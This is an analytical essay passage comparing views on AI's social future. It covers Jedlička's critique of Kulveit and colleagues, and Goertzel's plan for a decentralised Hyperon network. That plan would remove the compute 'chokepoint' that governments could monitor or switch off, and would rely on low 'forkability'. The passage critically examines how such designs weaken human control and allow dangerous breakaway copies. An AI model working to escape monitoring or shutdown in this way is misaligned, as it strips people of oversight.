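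In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history and people as mostly passive. In their account, each change reinforces the next, and little counteracts them. Jedlička expects people to respond to what they think AI will do well before it does it, much as depositors who fear a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Such reactions could slow or reverse the adoption of AI, or send countries in different directions.

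Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out organised resistance is incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mainly argue that it would be difficult, because companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This is a reason resistance might fail, but it doesn't show that it will. Even so, Jedlička considers major social conflict a real possibility.

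Strikes and taxes on wages give people influence only while employers need workers, but laws that people pass during that time can outlast it. For instance, people could secure part ownership of AI companies before their labour loses its value. Courts and governments would still have to be willing to enforce that ownership.

### Goertzel's network

Goertzel would rely on the network itself to keep AI safe. He does not trust a company or a government to control advanced AI, because he thinks companies ultimately serve their shareholders and governments serve their own power. He also criticises the leading developers' plans. Anthropic wants the option to slow or pause development, with ways for companies in different countries to verify that the others have stopped, but Goertzel thinks inspectors could verify a pause only if advanced AI needed huge data centres. OpenAI wants the United States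 to lead under a federal framework, but he thinks new abilities spread to everyone within months, whichever country leads.

His alternative is Hyperon, a system his own team is building. It combines neural networks with other methods, and he intends it to run on many ordinary computers without a central owner. He also claims that people could inspect its reasoning more easily than a language model's.

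If Hyperon succeeds, it will remove what Goertzel calls the "chokepoint", the small number of expensive machines that a government could monitor or switch off. That would weaken the most direct control that material dependence now gives people. Goertzel accepts this because he believes the chokepoint will disappear anyway.

He relies instead on what he calls low "forkability". Someone could copy the code, but not the living network, with its shared, constantly updated knowledge and its members' reputations. If the network improves by 10% a month and a copy outside it improves by only 2%, after a year the network will be about two and a half times as capable as the copy.

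This would be a strong form of continuing dependence, but Goertzel has not shown that it will exist. Language models so far are evidence against it, since a copy of the weights works almost as well outside the company that trained it. Goertzel also concedes that a weaker copy could still be dangerous. A breakaway group might need only a tenth of the network's general intelligence to design a deadly virus, a determined state might rebuild much of the network, and the richest members might take over its governance.

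The network would also have to keep depending on people. In Goertzel's account, contributions from both people and machines keep it ahead. If machines came to make nearly all of those contributions, a copy that left with enough machines would lose little by leaving the people behind, and people who withdrew in protest would hardly slow the network down.
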